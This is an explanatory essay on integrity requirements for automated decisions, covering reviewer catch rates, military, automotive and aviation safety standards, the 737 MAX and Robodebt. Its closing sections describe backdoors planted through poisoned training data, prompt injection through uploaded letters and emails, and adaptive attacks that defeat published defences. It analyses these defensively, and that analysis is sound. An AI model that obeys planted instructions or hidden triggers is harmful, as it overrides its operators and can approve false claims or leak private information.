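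The agency is in the second position. Its caseworkers caught 30% of seeded errors, so its software may make harmful errors in at most 1 in 700 claims. The actual rate is 1 in 100, which is seven times the limit with the caseworkers in place and ten times what the limit would be without them.

Mismeasuring the catch rate changes the requirement much more when the rate is high. If the agency measures 30% and the true figure is five points higher or lower, the permitted error rate moves only between 1 in 650 and 1 in 750. If it measures 90% and is off by the same amount, the permitted rate moves between 1 in 50 and 1 in 150. An organisation that relies on a high catch rate therefore needs a larger seeded-error test than one that assumes a low rate.

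The equation also treats *p* and *d* as independent, although reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. If the supplier improved the software to exactly 1 error in 700 claims, caseworkers would see a seventh as many errors as before and might catch fewer than 30% of them, which would put the agency over its limit again. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is the safer target where the agency can reach it, because the software would then meet the limit even if caseworkers caught nothing.

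### Choosing the limit

Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because the equation cannot supply *H*. A single limit on total errors can hide the most severe harms. Suppose that 950 of the agency's 1,000 harmful errors delay a payment by a few weeks and the other 50 lead to an eviction. Reviewers who caught 92% of the delays and 52% of the evictions would let through 76 delays and 24 evictions. That meets the limit of 100, but few people would accept it. The agency should set a separate limit for each level of severity and apply the equation to each. If it will tolerate five evictions a year, reviewers have to catch 90% of the errors that cause them, however well they do on delays.

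Volume also matters because, with *H* fixed, doubling the number of decisions halves the permitted error rate, and automation makes it easy to make more decisions. If the agency began to reassess every claim monthly, it would make 1.2 million decisions a year, and without review it could permit only 1 harmful error per 12,000 decisions. The agency could avoid this tightening by setting the limit as a share of decisions, but then the number of people harmed would grow with the volume.

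It is not obvious what counts as one decision for an AI agent. An agent that takes 100 steps to finish a task, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful error at each step, will make at least one such error in roughly one task in ten. Its error rate is therefore much lower per step than per task. Whoever sets the limit has to use the same unit for *N*, *p* and *H*.

### When review does net harm

So far the reviewers have only removed errors, but they also reverse correct decisions. Write *w* for the share of correct proposals they wrongly reverse. The total number of wrong decisions is then:

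*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) + *N* × (1 − *p*) × *w*

Review does more harm than good when *w* is greater than *p* × *d* ÷ (1 − *p*), because it then adds more errors than it removes. Each year, the agency's caseworkers correct 300 harmful errors and review 99,000 correct proposals. If they wrongly reverse more than about 0.3% of those correct proposals, they create more than 300 new errors, and claimants would be better off with no review.

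This standard is hard to meet. The software alone makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. If everyone worked like Ana, the imaginary caseworker who catches 30% of errors and rejects 1% of correct proposals, the agency would make 1,690. With Chloe's performance, the best of the four, it would still make 1,390, even though she catches 60% of errors. Most of the professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment would also have done better to follow the AI.

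The comparison counts the two kinds of error equally, but they often do unequal harm. A caseworker who wrongly reverses an approval may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while one who wrongly reverses a refusal costs the public some money. If the average wrongful reversal did a tenth as much harm as the average software error, the break-even rate would rise to about 3%, and Ana's review would be worth having. The agency can check this by sorting a sample of its reversals by who lost from them.

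The number of wrong decisions also depends on what happens after a caseworker objects. Suppose a second person checks each of Ana's 1,290 rejections against the original documents and judges 90% of them correctly. The agency would then make about 830 wrong decisions a year, fewer than with no review. At 12 minutes each, the second checks would take about an hour per working day.

Better software makes the standard even harder for reviewers to meet. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers who catch 30% of errors do net harm once they wrongly reverse more than about 1 correct proposal in 3,300. A review that was useful when the agency bought the software can become harmful as the software improves, even if the reviewers perform as well as before. This argument counts against routine accuracy checks but doesn't apply to reviews that claimants request.

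### Errors that arrive together

The equation gives an average, which is a good guide to a typical year only if errors occur independently. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no review, the agency would expect 100 harmful errors a year, and in about 95% of years the number would fall between 80 and 120. (Half of those years would exceed the limit, so an agency that wants to stay below 100 almost every year should aim for an average nearer 80.)

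Errors from one bad source cluster rather than spread out like this. Suppose somebody loads a wrong table of wage thresholds and nobody notices for 30 working days. At 400 claims a day, the software decides 12,000 claims from that table. If all of them were wrong, the agency would use up 120 years of its error allowance in six weeks. Even if the fault affected only the 2% of claims that come from one large employer, it would produce 240 errors, more than two years' allowance.

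An average can conceal this completely. A fault that ruined 1,000 claims once every ten years would average 100 a year and so would satisfy the equation, but the claimants would all need help in the same month. The integrity requirement therefore has to include a time limit for detecting a shared fault:

working days allowed = *H* ÷ (claims per day × share of claims affected)

This comes to a quarter of a working day, or about two hours, for a fault that affects every claim, and twelve and a half days for one that affects 2% of claims. Both figures assume that the software keeps deciding 400 claims a day. That pace suits 20 hours of daily review by caseworkers, and without them the software could decide a month's claims in an afternoon.

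Shared faults also qualify the conclusion that removing weak review changes little. Suppose caseworkers have a 30% chance of noticing each error caused by the faulty payslips. Eight such claims arrive each day, so the chance that somebody corrects at least one on the first day is about 94%. A review that misses most individual errors can therefore still reveal a shared fault quickly, provided caseworkers can see the original payslip and somebody looks for a pattern in their corrections. The agency currently meets neither condition, so its review is also poor at revealing shared faults.

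### The American military standard

Weapons engineers face a harder problem than the agency because they rarely have thousands of similar decisions from which to estimate an error rate. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, states that the probability of failure of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". It therefore bases the requirement on how bad the result of a failure could be and how much control the software has, both of which engineers can judge in advance.

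The version now in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which adds a first set of changes to the 2012 text. A May 2026 supplement to Air Force safety rules, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to MIL-STD-882E rather than a successor. The tables described here are from the 2012 text.

Smith (2012), a safety engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reduces the method to four steps in the conference talk *MIL-STD-882E*. Engineers identify a hazard, decide how much control the software has over it, combine that with the hazard's severity to find the required *level of rigour*, and then do the work and reassess the risk. The level of rigour is the depth of analysis and testing needed before anyone may rely on the software.

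Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic. A failure is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, significant, irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The standard sets the following requirements for catastrophic hazards.

| Control category | What can stop a software failure | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | No planned way to detect the failure and step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
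| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to act, or an operator must respond at once to what the software displays | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
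| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over anything safety-significant and supplies no safety information | None |

The required work increases as supervision decreases, as in the equation. But a single human check does not reduce the work at the top of the table. Software that relies on an operator to react to a display falls in category 2, where it needs the same analysis as software that nobody can stop. Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards as well as a person to complete the command. The officers of 1979 had something like these safeguards in their separate satellite and radar data, but the agency's caseworkers do not.

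Supervision makes more difference for hazards one step less severe, where moving from category 2 to category 1 adds a requirement to analyze the code. At the lowest severity, categories 1 to 4 all require only safety testing.

If engineers skip required work, they have to record the gap as a risk. At the top level of rigour they must record the risk as high, and the programme manager must then either pay for the work or formally prepare to accept a high risk. This rule is useful for any organisation because it requires somebody to decide what to do about missing evidence and document the decision. The Department of Defense also ranks safeguards by effectiveness, with procedures and training at the bottom, and advises against relying on those alone where a hazard is critical or catastrophic. An agency whose only protection against such a hazard is an instruction to "check carefully" would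 not be following that advice.

The severity scale also shows why shared errors matter. Judged by financial loss alone, wrongly refusing a $1,000 claim would be negligible, a category that covers any loss below $100,000. Wrongly refusing 12,000 such claims would withhold $12 million, which is catastrophic on the same scale. Although the standard was not written for welfare payments, an assessor in any field can ask how severe an error would be if it happened to everyone at once.

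### Learned models and code analysis

The top level of rigour assumes that engineers can learn how software will behave by studying its code. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, doubt that this is possible for machine learning. In conventional software, engineers can read each rule and test whether each condition in a decision changes the outcome as it should. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, so reading the program that runs it reveals little about what it will do. Testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems.

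Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work for the US Navy, describe a fictional case in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. The robots use satellite navigation for most of the route and a neural network to recognise the recipient at the end. Handing a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. If the network has autonomous or semi-autonomous control, the standard requires code analysis, and the researchers conclude that the required work would probably be impossible to complete.

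Until better methods exist, they recommend reducing either the severity of a failure or the software's autonomy. For a catastrophic hazard, they consider category 3 the safest achievable category when software controls hardware or supplies critical information. This is sensible if the added safeguards work. In the robot case, a separate device that checked the recipient's identity might catch most of the network's mistakes.

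The remedy has two weaknesses. First, Category 3 still requires an analysis of the design, and the researchers ask what that could mean when even a developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. Second, an organisation might lower the category on paper by adding an operator who approves whatever the software proposes, which would reduce the analysis required without making the system safer. Ben Green warned about this incentive.

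### Controllability in cars

Car makers use a scale that comes closer to measuring the catch rate. ISO 26262 is the international standard for *functional safety* in road vehicles, which concerns harm caused by malfunctions in their electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and *controllability* (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the driver or others at risk could avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the most demanding.

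A fault that makes the steering pull to one side at speed could kill someone (S3), and people often drive at speed (E4). The required level then depends on the driver.

| Controllability | Drivers who could avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

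The component needs only level B if the pull is so gentle that almost anyone could hold the wheel straight, but it needs level D if the pull would overpower many drivers. The share of drivers who fail to avoid the harm corresponds to 1 − *d* in the equation, and the scale's boundaries for that share are 1% and 10%.

The lowest class ranges from drivers who succeed 89% of the time to drivers who never do. Under this scheme, an agency whose reviewer catches 30% of errors would therefore have to meet the standard for unsupervised software. This rule is cruder than the equation, which would permit 1 error in 700 instead of 1 in 1,000, but it is prudent because it removes the temptation to count a weak check as a safeguard.

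The levels do not match the equation exactly. Moving from C1 to C2 can make failures to avoid harm ten times as common, so under the equation the component would have to be ten times as reliable. ISO 26262's targets for random hardware failures are one in 100 million hours of operation at level D and one in 10 million at levels B and C, though the target for B is only a recommendation. Levels B and C differ mainly in how thoroughly engineers must design and check the component.

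The evidence for a controllability rating can be thin. An annex to the standard suggests that a test in which all 20 drivers keep control supports a controllability level of about 85%, which is below the 90% boundary. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers with no failures. Drivers in a test also know that something may happen. A driver who has spent two hours watching a car steer itself is less alert to that possibility, as the safety driver in Tempe was. For a car with nobody at the wheel, engineers would normally have to assume C3, unless the people outside could get out of the way.

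*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, for military vehicles because the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, which is a serious gap for AI because a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky may have no broken part. ISO covers such shortcomings in a separate standard, ISO 21448, and added a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

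### Europe's AI levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI, and sorts systems by how much authority people give up to them. The levels below combine an EASA conference paper (2026) with the finer divisions in EASA's March 2024 concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information that feeds into no decision | Do not interact with it directly |
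| 1A and 1B | Adds to a person's abilities (1A) or helps them choose a decision or action (1B) | Make every decision and carry out every action |
| 2A and 2B | Chooses and carries out some actions, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) with a person | Oversee it throughout and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitor from a distance and can safeguard the operation |
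| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Take no part |

Most of this was still guidance or a proposal in September 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 and describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They were written to match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and they prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA first gave guidance on Level 3 in a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which it released in June 2026 and took comments on until 12 August.

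The integrity requirement depends on both the level and how bad a component's failure would be, which aviation grades from A for catastrophic to D for minor. In its 2024 paper, EASA said that it would initially accept no learned component in an aircraft at grades A or B, because methods of proving the hardest requirements did not yet exist. For *unsupervised learning*, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers, it would accept only grade D. The paper covers Levels 1 and 2, where a person decides or can override, so these limits apply even under human supervision.

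Faced with the same missing evidence, the Navy researchers Nagy and Sivapragasam would allow a learned model where the hazard is catastrophic if other safeguards reduced its autonomy, while EASA for now keeps such models out of the most critical functions. EASA's approach is harder to evade by adding a supervisor in name only, but it also excludes systems that might have made flying safer. For less critical functions, EASA may require an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup when the AI's output looks wrong. EASA is more likely to require this layer at higher AI levels.

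EASA's proposal for software tools used by aviation companies is the clearest official statement of the core relation. Under the proposal, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If a company relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. In the equation, full verification is a catch rate of 100%, at which the permitted error rate has no upper limit. A caseworker who reads the software's summary for three minutes is not verifying the output fully or independently, so under this rule the agency would have to prove the software's reliability as if no one were checking.

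### Do such tables give false precision?

A sceptic could say that all these schemes present guesses as measurements. They divide continuous risks into categories with sharp boundaries. In MIL-STD-882E's table of risks, a loss of $9.9 million that will probably happen at some point in a system's life counts as serious, while an equally likely loss of $10 million counts as high. An equally likely loss of $10 billion falls in the same cell as the $10 million one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that tables of this type can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

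The Department of Defense partly anticipates the criticism in its military standard, warning that the software table "is not an assessment of risk". The table only determines how much analysis engineers must do. For that purpose, it needs to rank software roughly correctly by how much scrutiny is required. It probably does, since few people would argue that software with more control over a deadlier hazard needs less scrutiny.

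Converting the categories back into probabilities can produce figures too small for any test to support. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) makes this conversion by multiplying the probability that software fails by the probability that each safeguard also fails, which has the same form as *p* × (1 − *d*). The paper assumes that an operator fails 1 time in 1,000 and a piece of hardware 1 time in 10,000. For a fictional missile launcher, its most optimistic calculation gives the probability of an accidental launch as about 1 in 10³².

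By default, Smith assumes that the software always fails, as military guidance recommends when there is no evidence to the contrary, and he offers his ranges as rough approximations. The assumption that operators fail only 1 time in 1,000 matters more. It implies a catch rate of 99.9%, far above what Anthropic's testers or the agency's caseworkers achieved. An operator who responds to a clear alarm with a rehearsed action should do much better than a bored reviewer, but someone has to measure how much better. If the operator actually failed 70% of the time, the calculated risk would be 700 times too low.

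Multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If three sensors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, multiplying gives a 1 in a trillion chance that all three fail together. But if all three rely on the same file, the true figure is close to the chance that the file is corrupted.

AI makes the numbers less stable. EASA notes that a learned system can be sensitive to changes in its surroundings, the quality of its data or the model itself, so an error rate measured last spring may not hold this autumn. Attackers also look for inputs on which a system fails. Benefits software that makes 1 error in 1,000 ordinary claims could get every claim wrong when they come from a fraudster who has discovered its weakness. The equation covers accidental errors, so someone who expects deliberate attacks has to assume a much higher *p* for the cases an attacker can choose.

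The objection is strong where failures are rare and catastrophic, because nobody can observe enough of them to check a probability. In those cases, engineers should use the tables to decide how much evidence to demand, and should distrust any small number they produce. The objection is weaker for an office that makes 100,000 similar decisions a year, because it can measure both *p* and *d* and repeat the measurement when the software changes.

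Even then, the agency should state its requirement as a range. Its seeded-error test gave a catch rate between 24% and 36%, which permits an error rate between about 1 in 760 and 1 in 640. If the test errors were easier to catch than real ones, the true requirement is closer to 1 in 1,000. The software's error rate is six to ten times too high under any of these figures, so a more precise estimate would not change what the agency has to do.

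## Securing the data a decision rests on

The benefits agency's software makes six to ten times as many harmful errors as the agency can accept. Better software would remove some of them, but it can't correct a decision based on another person's payslip or last year's address. To catch those errors, the agency has to check the data before the software uses it. It needs to know where each item came from, whether anyone has altered it, whether it is complete and current, whether an independent source confirms it, and whether its meaning matches its use in the decision.

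### Five checks and what they miss

| Question | Technique | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Provenance record, digital signature | A payslip from someone posing as an employer | An honest mistake by the real employer |
| Has anyone altered it? | Checksum, cryptographic hash | A file that a disk fault or an intruder changed | Anything already wrong when the file arrived |
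| Is it complete and current? | Required fields, range checks, freshness checks | A missing page, a negative wage, an expired document | A wrong value that looks plausible |
| Does an independent source agree? | Cross-validation | A misread wage, a faulty sensor | An error that both sources share |
| Does it mean what the decision assumes? | Written definitions, test cases worked by hand | A monthly wage treated as a weekly one | A misunderstanding common to everyone who wrote and tested the definition |

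A *provenance record* lists who created an item of data, when, and what people or programs have done to it since. It matters because data can go wrong at every handover.

Most techniques for detecting alteration depend on a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. If the agency recalculates the number later and gets a different result, the file has changed. A simple checksum detects accidental changes, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. A *cryptographic hash* is a checksum for which nobody can feasibly produce a second file with the same value. To create a *digital signature*, the sender combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

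A signature proves where a document came from, but the document can still be wrong. If an employer types $200 instead of $2,000 and signs the payslip, the signature is valid even though the wage is incorrect. Hashes have a similar limit, because they protect whatever the file contained when someone calculated them. If the agency hashes a record only after its software has misread the payslip, the hash will protect the incorrect record.

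Range checks reject implausible values. If the software reads a claimant's monthly wage of $2,000 as weekly, it calculates an income of about $8,700 a month. A rule that rejects anything above $10,000 a month would accept that figure. A stricter rule would catch it, but would still miss the same error for a part-time worker whose $500 a month became about $2,170.

Freshness checks compare the age of a fact with how quickly it tends to change. A date of birth doesn't change, while a wage may be out of date within weeks. The check has to use the date somebody last confirmed the fact, not the date on the file, because if a database fault restores last year's address, the file may carry today's date.

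*Cross-validation* means comparing a value with a source that is unlikely to contain the same mistake. If someone has earned $2,000 a month all year, the tax authority will have a record of $24,000, whereas reading the monthly wage as weekly gives $104,000. The false figure is 4.33 times the true one, and an average month has 4.33 weeks, so a caseworker could quickly guess the cause. But if the employer's payroll program produced both the payslip and the tax record, an error in that program would appear in both. A disagreement also shows only that at least one source is wrong, so someone has to consult a third to find out which.

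### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but the software that mattered most used only one of them. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these changes made the control column feel lighter near a stall than FAA rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps up.

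On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated. The error was 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. Nobody noticed it during the repair, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested the sensor properly after fitting it.

The false reading made MCAS push the nose down. The pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches, but releasing a switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. The movements added up until the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

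The pilots had the authority to switch off the automatic trim, but little of the information they needed to decide to. World of Aviation reports that Indonesian investigators found no guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals or training. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, disabled the automatic trim and landed safely. That crew did not report the fault, so the next pilots knew nothing of it. Those pilots also had to deal with several alarms and many calls from air traffic control.

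Pilots also had little time to respond. Official guidance assumed that they would react to such a fault within four seconds. According to Courthouse News, a congressional investigation found that Boeing had simulator data in which the response took more than ten seconds, and had not shared it with the regulator.

After the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Invalid data from the left sensor had triggered MCAS four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The procedure was the main protection during those months, and it depended on pilots recognising the fault and acting quickly.

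The faulty sensors on the two flights failed differently. Ethiopian investigators reported in 2019 that the reading from their plane's left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees in under a second, while the right one showed about 15. A range check would probably have rejected that jump, but it might well have accepted the Lion Air reading, which was wrong by a smaller and steadier amount. Comparing the left and right sensors on each plane would have exposed both faults.

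Boeing's redesigned MCAS makes that comparison and ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The disagreement alert is now standard on every aircraft. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required a final independent check after a sensor repair, and a test of both sensors on each aircraft before the aircraft returned to service. These changes followed the broader principle that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

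When two sensors disagree, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong, so the software has to stop using both. Boeing could accept this because tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with MCAS on or off. The benefits agency has no such harmless fallback, because if it stops every claim on which two sources disagree, some families will wait for rent money they are entitled to.

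Engineers knew about the danger of a single sensor long before 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes the original design as contrary to long-standing engineering principles and to an FAA requirement. The committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote that report, concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was at fault. They also blamed production pressure and poor oversight, so relying on a single sensor was only part of the problem.

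### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Comparing data sources can do harm when the sources measure different things. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with an average of their annual income. If the average was higher, the government asked the recipient to disprove it and demanded repayment from anyone who could not, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

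In an invented example, a recipient earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Her annual income was $26,000, which averaged to $1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above $100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of $5,850, although she owed nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $6,435.

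The annual figure came from the tax office, nobody had tampered with it, and it covered the whole year, but it did not measure what the decision depended on. The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show. Employers did not have to report the period of work more precisely than the financial year. The disagreement between the two sources was therefore a reason to ask questions, but the scheme treated it as proof of a debt.

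Officials used to ask those questions. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview. For years, the welfare department had matched its records with the tax office's and picked out the roughly 20,000 files a year most likely to involve overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result was accurate.

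Robodebt removed most of this work to save money. The government planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. That was about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. It expected recipients to explain the discrepancies online, and officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Some recipients had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's site had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

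In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases would have gone unanswered, and the system would have averaged the income in each of them. Some letters went to old addresses, so outdated contact data led directly to income data being misinterpreted. People who did log on could also trigger averaging by confirming that their annual total was correct, and nobody warned them of this.

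The scheme also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016.

The Royal Commission found that averaging often produced errors and did not comply with the law. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The two counts of people may differ because they cover different groups. The government eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them.

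A written definition of "income" might have exposed the problem, but the department responsible for welfare policy already knew of it, because its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while it was preparing the proposal in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful.

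Documents about data are of limited use if only the people who want a project to succeed can read them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials record the sources and assumptions behind such measures and give them to the finance department to test. It also recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An outside expert could have found that the averaging rule was wrong by testing it on one recipient who had worked for half the year.

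### Poisoned training data

Nobody was trying to deceive the software in either of these cases, but AI systems also have to cope with deliberate deception. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds material to a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The result is often a *backdoor*, which means the model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

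Developers train large language models partly on text from the public internet, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of their training text.

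The experiment undermines the assumption that a huge dataset makes a small amount of poisoned data harmless. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage, though, and the experiment does not establish that an attacker could plant something subtler as easily, or that the number stays the same for much larger models.

The usual data checks offer partial protection. Hashing a dataset after review lets a developer detect changes made before training, but it doesn't help if the reviewers missed poisoned data. Ordinary accuracy tests are also weak, because a backdoored model gives normal answers until the trigger appears. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, adds that an attacker can poison a model's training data and wait years before exploiting it. Provenance records for training data would at least let a developer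 trace which models were trained on a source later found to be malicious.

Training data can mislead a model even when no attacker has tampered with it. If Australia had trained a model on the Robodebt scheme's past decisions, the model would have learned to find debts where there were none. A benefits agency should therefore ask its supplier whose decisions the software learned from and whether anyone checked that those decisions were right.

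### Text that works as an instruction

In prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where a finished model will read it, without needing access to the training data. For example, a claimant might upload a letter that includes an instruction to the agency's software to approve the claim. Even if the letter is genuine, unaltered, complete and recent, the instruction could change the decision.

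This happens because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as a single sequence of *tokens*, or pieces of words. Schneier and Raghavan note that there is no way to mark some tokens as more privileged than others. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because its usefulness depends on following instructions written in ordinary language.

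Attacks of this type have worked on widely used products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An outsider could send an email whose text led Copilot to leak internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

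Published defences have often been weaker than they first appeared. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attempts to make a model break its rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They were skilled and had plenty of attempts, so a casual attacker would do worse. But someone who stands to gain from a false benefits claim can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

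### Biba's rule and the open web

Computer scientists had a rule against this kind of exposure long before language models. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a US research organisation, proposed giving every program and item of data an integrity level that reflects how much trust it deserves. Under his strict policy, a program may not write data to a level above its own or read data from a level below it, so a trusted program cannot read unreliable data. Secrecy rules work in the opposite direction, for example by stopping a junior clerk from reading secret files.

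If the benefits agency applied the strict policy literally, the software that decides claims could never read anything a claimant had uploaded, so it couldn't process any claims. A useful system needs a way to move low-trust data up a level. David Clark and David Wilson described one in 1987, in which a certified procedure takes in unverified data and either converts it into trusted data or rejects it. The five data checks can do this for a wage or a date, because software can test whether a number is in range and matches another record. There is no comparable test for whether a paragraph of text is safe for a language model to read.

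Biba also described a more flexible policy, the low-water mark. A program may read low-trust data, but its own trust level then falls to match, so it can no longer change anything more trusted. Under this policy, an AI agent that opened one unknown web page would lose the right to alter an official record or send a payment. Many people want an agent because it can both read unknown pages and act on what it finds, for instance by comparing hotels on the web and then booking one.

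Agents that read the open web and act on what they find therefore routinely break Biba's rule. Schneier and Raghavan use the OODA loop, a model of combat decisions devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, to analyse this problem. In the loop, a pilot repeatedly observes, orients (makes sense of what he sees), decides and acts. Boyd wanted pilots to complete it faster than their opponents. Speed is little help to an AI agent if its opponent wrote the web page it is reading, and acting faster leaves the agent less time to verify anything.

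Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can have only two of three qualities: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. They think AI itself cannot do the checking, so a smart and secure agent is slow. A fast and secure one must have limited abilities. They doubt that developers can add integrity to today's systems, and ask whether the architecture permits it at all.

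The essay argues its case without reporting an experiment. Its claim that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in current language models fits the results of Nasr and colleagues, but Schneier and Raghavan go too far when they write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that hospitals and shops are fairly reliable even though they depend on fallible people. Engineers also make reliable systems from unreliable parts, by combining parts that fail independently. This is harder with AI because the same malicious text may work against two copies of one model, or even two models with similar training.

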